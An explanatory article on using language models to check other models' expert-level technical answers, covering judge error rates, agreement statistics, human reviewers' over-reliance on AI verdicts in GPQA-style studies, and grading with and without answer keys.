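# Using language models to check other models' expert-level technical answers

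## What a model checker does and how its verdicts are scored

Language models now answer technical questions whose answers only a specialist could check. Specialists are scarce and slow, so people often have another language model check the answers. That model reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

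Suppose a graduate chemistry exam asks about heating (2E,4Z,6E)-octatriene, a chain of eight carbon atoms, until it closes into a ring. The question is whether the ring's two methyl groups end up on the same side (cis) or on opposite sides (trans). A model replies with a fluent paragraph about orbital symmetry and concludes "trans". The right answer is cis. Light would produce trans, so the paragraph may well be sound except at one step. A reader who doesn't know chemistry can't spot the error, and would have the same problem with most questions in GPQA, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions. The reader therefore pastes the question and the answer into another model and asks whether the answer is right.

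The model that gives the verdict is the checker (also called a "judge", "grader" or "verifier" in the literature), and the model that wrote the answer is the checked model. If someone has independently established the correct answer, the checker can work from an answer key and only has to compare the two, for example by noticing that one says "trans" and the other "cis". Such a key isn't detailed enough for grading a long explanation, so graders use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *ChemArgus* (2026), a set of chemistry test questions, uses both methods. A program compares structures, equations and computed values with the key, and it accepts different ways of writing the same molecule. A separate model session marks explanations and experimental reasoning point by point, and people review the verdicts in which it reports low confidence. A solution with nine of ten derivations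 right earns nine tenths of the points.

The reader with the octatriene answer has neither a key nor a rubric. This is checking without a key, in which the checker judges from the question, the answer and perhaps some evidence, such as passages from papers.

### Where model grading came from

Model grading began with chat assistants, whose replies to open questions rarely match any stored answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap way to grade these replies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare two replies, score a single reply, or grade replies against a reference solution. On MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 and a human labeller preferred the same reply 85% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 81% for two human labellers.

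That agreement is about which reply is better, not whether a reply is right. Early results on correctness were much worse. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer 14 times. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included an answer GPT-4 had produced without seeing the answers under review. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but reading a wrong solution misled it. The test was tiny and the model has long been superseded, but the order of the three results explains why so much later work focuses on what the checker sees.

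In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. No system at the time broadly exceeded human ability, so they used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then use the model to get the best answers they can, and experts mark the results only at the end. In a first trial, which used existing answer keys instead of experts, people who could question a chat model beat that model by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

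The supervisor in that trial was a person helped by a model. A second model can replace the person, an arrangement that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call "a default instrument of AI oversight" in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They add that agreement between two models cannot show whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

### When checking is easier than answering

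People use models as checkers in the hope that checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. Otherwise, a checker good enough to trust could have answered the question itself. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an example from software. People overlook many bugs in a large body of code, but once a model has pointed out a suspected bug, judging whether it is real takes far less work than finding it.

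Substitution is the clearest case of a check that is easier than finding the answer. One MT-Bench question asks for an x that satisfies 4x³ − 9x − 14 = 0. Finding x = 2 takes some searching, while testing it takes one line: 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. This confirms that 2 is a solution, but a further argument is needed to show that it is the only real one.

A checker can go through a proof step by step, even though a proof offers nothing to substitute. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that three leading models of the time had written to recent olympiad-level problems, and had mathematicians mark all 1,860 steps. The marking took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours a solution. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models, produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. It did much better as a checker of whole solutions, with a balanced accuracy of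 78% (the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing scores 50%). That fits the idea that a model can check work it could not have produced, but not every model can do this. The weaker checkers in the study marked nearly every step correct.

The principle that checking is easier than solving gets part of its appeal from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution, although nobody has proved it. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief doesn't apply to problems outside the class, where checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. In practice, someone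 who orders a program can reject an obscure one and ask for something plainer. A reader can do the same with a checked model's answer when many answers are acceptable. This helps less with the octatriene question, which has one answer, although the reader could still ask for a clearer derivation.

The number of acceptable answers also affects whether checking is easier than answering. If there is only one, anybody who can answer the question can also check it, by working out the answer and comparing. If there are many, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out, answering can become the easier task, because the answerer needs only one of them while the checker has to rule on borderline cases. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei compares the effort of doing and checking various everyday tasks. A finished sudoku is far quicker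 to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a one-line claim that some diet is healthy could take years to test. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, since an answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem.

Some expert questions ask for a bare fact, such as a measured melting point, which is awkward to check. A checker can't test the answer by substituting it into a problem or following a chain of steps, so without an answer key or a source it has only its memory. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models were somewhat better at checking facts from memory than at recalling them. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled about 50%. When the researchers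 proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. This advantage disappeared for facts that few people write about, such as old lottery numbers, which the models could neither recall nor recognise. More reasoning did not noticeably improve overall accuracy at either task, as one would expect if there is nothing to work out. When the researchers trained smaller models on an updated fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when checking.

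The other awkward case is a figure that summarises a whole literature. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) uses 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a type of thin-film cell, with answers computed from 45,441 records of experimental devices. A typical question might ask for the median efficiency of a group of devices. A wide range of values would look plausible, and the only real check is to gather the records and compute the median again. The checker received at most eight retrieved passages in the paper's tests, which is not enough to verify the answer.

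### Two kinds of error

A checker's errors are measured by two rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes as correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong. A single accuracy figure hides the difference between them, which can be large. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against a list of ten elements for each question. It marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present and 0.1% of the present elements as absent. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found that most of the older models they tested as checkers also tended towards "correct" when in doubt. This tendency is worse than the opposite one for anyone who plans to rely on the accepted answers.

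Such a person cares about two further quantities. Coverage is the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and precision is the share of the accepted answers that are in fact correct. Both follow from the error rates once we know p, the share of the checked model's answers that are right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the first relation, and the second comes directly from it:

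coverage = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

precision = p × (1 − false rejection rate) ÷ coverage

The results of these formulas depend heavily on p. In a hypothetical example, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones is given 100 answers to easier questions and 100 to harder ones.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 100 | 80 | 30 |
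| Right answers accepted | 72 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 28 |
| Coverage | 80% | 55% |
| Precision | 90% | 49% |

The checker is the same on both sets, but only about half of the answers it accepts on the harder questions are right. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, on both sets. This raises the odds from 4:1 to 9:1 on the easier questions, but only from 3:7 to 27:28 on the harder ones. Rejections are more reliable on the harder set, where 42 of the 45 rejected answers are wrong, compared with 12 of 20 on the easier set. The checker is therefore still of some use for rejecting wrong answers to hard questions. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues on similar grounds against choosing judges by precision, since it changes with the mix of right and wrong answers even when the judge's two error rates stay the same.

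A real checker did not do much better. Without an answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers to the solar-cell questions and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. Because only 20.4% of the answers were right, even an 11.1% false acceptance rate meant that about 38% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

A checker's acceptance rate can match the checked model's true accuracy even when the checker is unreliable. In the easier column of the table, 80 answers are right and the checker accepts 80, although it passes 40% of the wrong answers. The two figures match because the 8 wrong answers it accepts offset the 8 right ones it rejects. On the harder set, the acceptance rate is 55% but the true accuracy is 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a similar case, a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. That judge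 overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. In general, the acceptance rate is correct only when the true accuracy equals the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates.

### Agreement beyond chance

Studies often report how frequently a checker's verdict matches the truth. This raw agreement flatters checkers when one verdict dominates. On the solar-cell questions, a program that rejected every answer unread would be in agreement with the truth 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the part of agreement that chance would produce:

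κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the checker accepted the same number of answers at random, which equals p × coverage + (1 − p) × (1 − coverage). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For Claude Opus 5.5 without a key, pₒ was 0.849. With 20.4% of answers right (p) and 23.0% accepted (coverage), pₑ is 0.66, so kappa is about 0.56. The program that rejects everything scores 0. The invented checker scores 0.50 on the easier questions and 0.40 on the harder ones, so kappa also depends on both the checker and the set of questions.

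The gap between raw agreement and kappa varies a lot. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.9% agreement on MT-Bench with a kappa of only 0.51, and 95.6% on RewardBench, another test set for judges, with a kappa of 0.90. Thakur and colleagues found that checkers with more than 90% raw agreement could still put a model's score over 10 points away from the human figure. They also doubt kappa, because its chance term takes the checker's own acceptance rate as given and so partly adjusts away leniency that should be measured. They prefer Scott's pi, which computes chance from the pooled verdicts of both sides. Identifying which kind of error the checker makes still requires the two rates, since neither raw agreement nor kappa separates them.

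The invented example probably makes the checker look too good, because it holds both error rates fixed as the questions get harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checkers recognise correct answers less often on harder problems, while their success at catching wrong ones doesn't vary predictably with difficulty. If the invented checker accepted 70% of right answers on the harder set instead of 90%, its precision there would drop from 49% to 43%. Stronger models also make errors that are harder to spot, so a false acceptance rate measured on a weak model's answers may be too low for a strong model's.

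## Why non-experts cannot do the checking alone

The obvious alternative to a model checker is a careful person with a search engine. Most such readers failed when Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested them while building the question set described in *GPQA*. The task was nearly the same as giving an intelligent reader who never studied chemistry half an hour to find out whether the answer to the octatriene question is cis or trans.

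### How GPQA tested people outside their field

Rein and colleagues hired people who had PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards them, to write multiple-choice questions in their own specialities. Another specialist in the same field answered each question and suggested changes. The writer revised it, and a further specialist answered the new version. Three non-experts then tried it. They were specialists from the other fields, with PhD-level training of their own, and could use the whole web except language-model assistants. Writers earned bonuses when specialists got a question right and when non-experts got it wrong, which encouraged questions that were clear to a colleague and hard to look up.

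On the main set of 448 questions, the non-experts scored 34% after spending an average of more than 30 minutes searching per question. That is about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting slips they admitted once they had read the question writer's explanation. Of the questions they still missed, some probably had wrong answer keys and others were probably too far from the specialist's own area. One expert's verdict on one question is therefore far from certain, though much more reliable than a non-expert's.

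Most published model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which leading models have scored above 90% since late 2025. Rein and colleagues included a question in Diamond only if the specialists agreed with the writer's answer and at most one of the three non-experts got it right. This rule lowers the non-experts' score on Diamond. Suppose every non-expert has a 34% chance of answering each question correctly. All three will miss a question 28.7% of the time, and exactly one will get it right 44.4% of the time. The rule keeps only those questions, and the non-experts' average score on them is 20%. The recorded non-expert score on Diamond is about 22%, which is worse than guessing. Selection explains nearly all of the drop from 34%, so 34% is the better estimate of what such people can do.

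GPQA's non-experts had to answer the questions themselves. Checking a model's answer is easier in one respect, because the answer contains terms to search for and claims to test, but the checker may also believe the answer when it is wrong.

### People against a model on the same questions

If the low score on Diamond comes partly from selection, a fresh group of people should do better on it, and one did. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine question sets, ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI assistants. One set was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions from many fields. They gave the items to 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Three to five people answered each item, while the model answered each one 20 times and its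 most common answer counted.

| Test items | Individual people | Majority vote of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (88) | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (88) | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Eight sets together (952) | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

(The total leaves out the ninth set, simple factual questions of which the model got 98% right.)

The human scores on Diamond may well be too high. Participants could use the web and AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone, and the correct answer to every GPQA question was listed first, though Xu and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. However, participants spent only about three minutes per question on average, a tenth of the time GPQA's non-experts took, which could have lowered their scores.

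Overall scores matter less for checking than how much the two sets of errors overlap, because a human reviewer helps only where the model is wrong and the reviewer is right. That happened on 8.9% of items. The model was wrong on 31.1%, so a majority of people had the right answer for fewer than three in ten of its mistakes. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%. The best rule the team found used how confident the model and the people said they were. It raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

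Expert questions produced few of these useful disagreements, with GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam each contributing between 5 and 14. On a set of factual search questions, a single search could settle every item that people got right and the model got wrong. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini would presumably make fewer errors, and they would be harder for people to catch.

### What people do with a model's answer

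In the first test, people worked without seeing the model's answers. For a second test, Xu and colleagues took the items on which GPT-5-mini reported the least confidence and showed 46 new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test items, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

Most of that gain came from items that the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items that the model had got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right, and still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong. They also gave too much weight to whichever answer came first. On some GPQA Diamond items, the right answer was the model's second suggestion, and most people did not choose it.

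Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which means trusting a system's output when one should not. The term is slightly strong for these figures, because people's accuracy did not fall on the items the model got wrong. The suggestions mostly just failed to help there. But a reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and suggestions that help mainly when the model is right do little to help with that.

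Splitting questions into parts worked badly on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered the ones it was confident about, asked people to do the rest, and then combined the results. This got one of 12 questions right, while the majority answer from unaided people was right on six. Most of the questions it got wrong required several pieces of specialist knowledge at once, such as reading a spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry. On some questions the model answered every part itself, with at least 90% confidence, and still reached the wrong answer. Twelve questions is a very small sample, but this kind of failure is plausible because people cannot fix a mistake in a part that the system never flags for them.

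### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Three minutes per question may be too short for a serious attempt at checking. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave participants more time and, in one study, the chance to cross-examine the model. In that study, 192 people each received four two-option questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Participants gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. They also had advice on how to question it, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about a single fact from its explanation to see whether it gave the same reply.

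Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Had they simply copied the model's direct answers, they would have scored 75%, because the researchers had arranged for exactly three of each person's four answers to be right. That left each participant with one question on which the model was wrong, or 192 cases in all. Participants ended up right in 72 of them, or 37.5%, on questions where a coin toss gets half. (Anyone who stayed at 50–50 counted as wrong, which makes the comparison a little harsh.)

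Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out what had gone well. In 20 of them, the model's replies supported the right answer this time, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40, the participant had noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or had pieced the answer together from them. Cross-examination can therefore work, but it depends on inconsistency in the replies, and there is none to catch when the model is consistently wrong.

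Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%), and the team had not planned the analysis of wrong answers in advance. The result is still one of the few signs in this literature that non-experts can be helped when the model is wrong. Reading both arguments resembles a single round of debate between two models.

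The second study gave participants access to outside sources and time to use them, which the first had not. The team hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points worth researching, written by GPT-4.

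Participants without the list scored 74% and those with it 73%. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers unread would have scored 75%, so by this measure roughly 1,700 hours of research brought no improvement. The list may have failed because it was poor, since experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to help a non-expert. Another ten people did the research without seeing any model answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first does harm, but their results suggest that some non-experts research better than others.

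The most worrying result is that participants put a higher probability on GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong, although the increase was smaller in those cases. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, which the later participants received, did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and that each one a reader verifies increases the reader's trust in the conclusion.

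This could easily happen with the octatriene answer. A reader who looked up its claims would learn that orbital symmetry does govern such reactions and that rings with the methyl groups on opposite sides do form. Both facts are correct and seem to support "trans". Searching for the individual claims may never reveal the one faulty step, the use of the rule for light-driven reactions.

### Gains that may not come from checking

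These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier trial by Bowman and colleagues, whose participants talked to a chat model and then outscored it by about 10 points. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that trial's data to find out why. One of its two tasks used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. On that task, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been catching errors, longer conversations should have led to better answers.

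A much simpler strategy would explain this: people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. For example, a person who knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the rest would score 47.5% alone. If a model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, copying it instead of guessing would raise the person's score to 30 + 0.65 × 70, or 75.5%. That is 10.5 points above the model's score, without any checking. This advantage comes entirely from questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong, so it should shrink as models improve. Non-experts can answer few such questions on tests like GPQA.

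The reanalysis does not prove that this is what happened. People probably talk longer about harder questions, and they get more of those wrong however good the conversation is. The pattern also does not appear in the trial's other task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words. Conversations there were equally long before right and wrong answers. Someone who has skimmed a story can judge a model's account of it in ways that someone with no knowledge of law or medicine cannot judge a legal or medical argument, so the gains on the story task may have come from real checking.

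The trial was also small. Bowman and colleagues used five people per task and excluded the best one from each group's results, because that person had outperformed the model without help and so didn't count as a non-expert in this design. On MMLU, the excluded person scored 84% unaided and the others scored 57%. On the stories, the scores were 89% and 49%. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves results from four people on each task.

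### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If people rely too heavily on a model's verdict, one remedy is to hide it from them. A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tried this. The task was to judge whether single sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers built a checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Across all 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, unaided people were right about 69% of the time and the checker about 60%. The researchers focused on those 280 sentences, comparing nine groups who saw different parts of the checker's output with one group who saw none of it.

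Only one version improved people's overall accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict. On sentences that the checker had judged correctly, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. It did not fall on sentences that the checker had judged wrongly, where people scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided. Showing everything, including the verdict, raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the checker was right, but pushed it below the unaided score when the checker was wrong. The losses from this over-reliance cancelled most of the gains.

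The team then used the checker's verdict wherever it was confident, and the majority vote of people who had the quotations everywhere else. This combination reached 91.3% on the full set, better than either people or the checker alone.

The benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, practice had raised their unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the complete output, with verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. Anyone who reads English can compare a sentence about a public fact with a quotation from a web page, but a quotation from an organic chemistry textbook helps only a reader who can apply it to the molecule in question, and more practice would not give other readers that ability.

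### Where assisted reviewers caught the mistakes

The best results for human review come from a legal task involving default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who never responded to the case. Courts in Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests a year for these judgments in debt collection alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases against seven legal requirements. Some worked unaided, while others saw recommendations from an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each with supporting quotations from the case file.

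The students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, so they can't simply have been copying it. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They repeated some errors that unaided students avoided, but the assistant prevented more errors than it caused. Defective cases were rare, and much of the gain came from students rejecting fewer sound cases. Only six of the 204 reviewed cases failed the requirement that the file prove who had owned the debt, and students found half of those failures with or without help.

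This assistant showed its verdict and explanation together, the same combination that had misled people in the Google DeepMind study. The results probably differed because of the people and the task. The students had legal training and had just spent 80 minutes learning these rules, so they were not non-experts in the sense that matters here. Without help, they were already right about 88% of the time. The answers were also all in the file, which ran to about 55 pages. When the assistant reported that the complaint gave December 4, 2022 as the date of the last payment, a student could check the date on page 2 of the complaint. The hard part was finding the right page, and the assistant did that. Accuracy rose most on the requirements where people had to search many pages for a particular fact, and hardly changed on the one that mainly required comparing the amounts in two documents.

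Someone who does not know chemistry cannot settle the octatriene question just by looking it up. A textbook table of reaction rules comes closest, but to use it, the reader has to count the electrons that take part, pick the right rule, and work out which way the two methyl groups turn as the ring closes.

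## Checking against an answer key, against evidence, or with neither

Whoever sets up a model checker could give it that textbook table too. They decide what the checker sees besides the question and the answer it is checking. For the octatriene question, it could see the correct answer ("cis"), a page from the textbook, or nothing more. This decision can matter more than the choice of model. On the solar-cell questions that Han and colleagues studied, a small open model with the answer key gave more accurate verdicts than Claude Opus 5.5 gave without it.

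### How a checker uses a key

To grade with a key, the checker finds the final answer in the reply, decides whether it means the same as the key, allows for a small numerical difference where the question calls for one, and gives a verdict.

The final answer is easiest to find when the question prescribes its form. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample chemistry question about a series of ring closures, similar to the octatriene question but harder. It asks for each closure as "[nπ]-con" or "[nπ]-dis", where n is the number of electrons involved and the ending shows whether the two ends of the chain turn the same way (con) or opposite ways (dis). A simple program could compare such answers with a key.

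Other replies are harder to compare with the key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the force between the ends of a long molecule when they are close together. The model gave a general formula and then its simplified form for small distances, with a minus sign to show attraction. The key contained only the simplified form, without the sign. The grader marked the answer wrong, although a physicist judged it equivalent to the key.

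Algebra causes more trouble than units or rounding, because one expression can take many forms. In another of their examples, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. The question came from PHYBench, whose grading program measures how much editing would turn one expression into the other, and the program gave the model's answer a score of zero.

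Physicists working with Ansari and colleagues reviewed the answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the graders of four question sets had rejected. Rule-based programs grade two of the sets, and most of the answers they rejected were right answers to sound questions (40 of 56 on PHYBench and 48 of 74 on PRISM-Physics). A much smaller share of rejections was wrong when a language model was involved in the grading. The physicists blamed the grader for 3 of 22 rejections on UGPhysics, which adds a model's opinion to its program, and for 4 of 98 on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which a model grades. These counts cover only rejections, so they don't measure how often model graders accept wrong answers.

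One way to avoid the problem is to ask for a number. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, many of which have a formula as their natural answer. They considered having a model translate each formula into standard notation so that an algebra program could compare it with the key, but decided the translation would add a new source of error. Instead, they gave values for the quantities in the problem, including some irrelevant ones, and asked for the numerical result. This can miss an error if a wrong formula gives the right number for the chosen values (x² and x³ are equal when x is 1), so awkward numbers are best. The method also doesn't suit every question. One of the 50 asks for a differential equation that reproduces a given curve.

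A checker needs a tolerance for numerical answers, and the right one depends on the question. Han and colleagues required a value from a single paper to be within 1% of the key and a median to be within 5%, so if the key gave a median of 16.0%, any answer from 15.2% to 16.8% would pass. Counts had to match exactly. A comparison between two materials had to get the direction right and come within 25% of the true difference. A checker given a key but no tolerance must choose one itself, and may not choose the same one every time.

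Even a perfect comparison with the answer key tests only the final answer, so half of all random guesses at the octatriene question would pass. Phan and colleagues therefore encouraged question writers to change a question, for example by adding answer options, if models reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Graders need a rubric to judge the reasoning.

### The same answers with and without a key

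Han and colleagues had six systems answer each of their 755 questions, which produced 4,530 answers. All six used the small open model Qwen3-14B. One answered from memory, four searched the scientific literature in different ways, and one could also query the database of device records. Three checkers then judged every answer once with the answer key and its tolerance rule, once with the retrieved passages (plus the queries and results, for the database system), and once with only the question and the answer.

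| Checker | What it saw | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
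| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

With the key, Opus made fewer than 30 mistakes in 4,530 verdicts. The retrieved material helped little compared with having neither, raising kappa by less than the uncertainty in either figure. Asking again would not have helped much, since Opus repeated 97.3% of its verdicts when it regraded a sample without the key.

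The key did not make the small models reliable. Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of the wrong answers even when given the right one, so comparing an answer with the key is not trivial for a model of that size. Without the key, both small models did little better than chance. They ranked the system that answered from memory first of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, which Qwen3-14B itself had written, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%.

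### Why the passages did not help

There were at most eight passages, totaling about 2,400 words, while many of the questions concerned hundreds of papers. A passage that reports a higher value can disprove a claimed maximum, but eight passages cannot confirm that no other paper exceeds it, or that a count of 140 papers is correct.

A median is no easier to check from eight passages. Suppose the efficiencies in a large group of devices have a median of 16% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the passages reported eight of these devices chosen at random, their median would typically miss the true one by about 1.6 points, twice the tolerance of 0.8. Real search results are also not a random sample, because a search engine picks the passages that best match the wording of the question. Comparisons between materials and trends over time require several medians. Opus did no better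 than chance on either without the answer key (kappa of at most 0.09), but reached a kappa of about 0.9 on both with it.

More surprisingly, the passages hardly helped with values from a single paper. Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers to these questions when it had no reference material, and 30.0% when it had the passages. A typical paper reports many cells, including the best one, untreated controls and secondary designs. If an answer gives an efficiency of 16.5%, the checker may find that figure in the passage but be unable to tell which cell it belongs to.

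Han and colleagues conclude that grading in the physical sciences requires answer keys computed from measurement records. Their results support this well for statistics about a literature, but less well for questions that a strong checker can work out. A textbook page on ring closures contains the rule that settles the octatriene question, so it should help a checker far more than eight passages help with a median.

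### Errors inside a database query

When Opus saw only the question and the answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that could query the database, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the systems that only searched text. The database system produced about a tenth of all the wrong answers in the study but over 40% of the wrong answers that Opus accepted.

When Opus could read the queries, it found some that computed a mean instead of a median, some that mixed lead-free tin cells with cells containing both tin and lead, and some that counted materials with three types of positive ion as having two. Each mistake yields a precise figure from real devices, probably in a believable range, so a judge can't detect the mistake from the reply's two to five sentences alone. Access to the queries and their results reduced the false acceptance rate to 26.0%, which still means missing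 about one error in four. Access to the answer key reduced it to 0.8%.

These errors distorted the system's score. Without the key, Opus passed 66.4% of the system's answers, although only 52.6% were right, and about a third of the answers it passed were wrong. With the queries, it passed 52.2%, but this was close to the true rate only because it rejected 24.2% of the right answers, which offset the wrong ones it still accepted.

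The same thing happened across all six systems. With the retrieved material, Opus passed 20.8% of the answers, and 20.4% were actually right. The two percentages are close because Opus accepted about 320 wrong answers and rejected about 310 right ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

### Two checkers with the same key

Few people can compute a key for every question from a database, as Han and colleagues did, so a common way to test a grader is to have a second model grade the same answers. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) did this with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Thirty-eight models answered four versions of each problem five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses. A fixed rule marked 7,434 of them, mainly short answers that it could safely match with the key. Grok 4.3, which had the key and the worked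 solution, marked the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro then regraded 2,750 responses and agreed with Grok on 97.6%.

This is strong agreement. About 56% of the answers of this type passed, so the two models would agree on roughly 51% by chance, and kappa is about 0.95. The scores evidently depend little on which model does the grading. If the models made mistakes independently, each would be wrong on about 1.2% of responses.

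But agreement between the two graders doesn't rule out mistakes that both make. If the key is wrong, for example, both will reject the right answer. Opus's kappa of 0.982 with the key is better evidence that a strong model can do the comparison, because Han and colleagues tested its verdicts against a computed result rather than another model's opinion.

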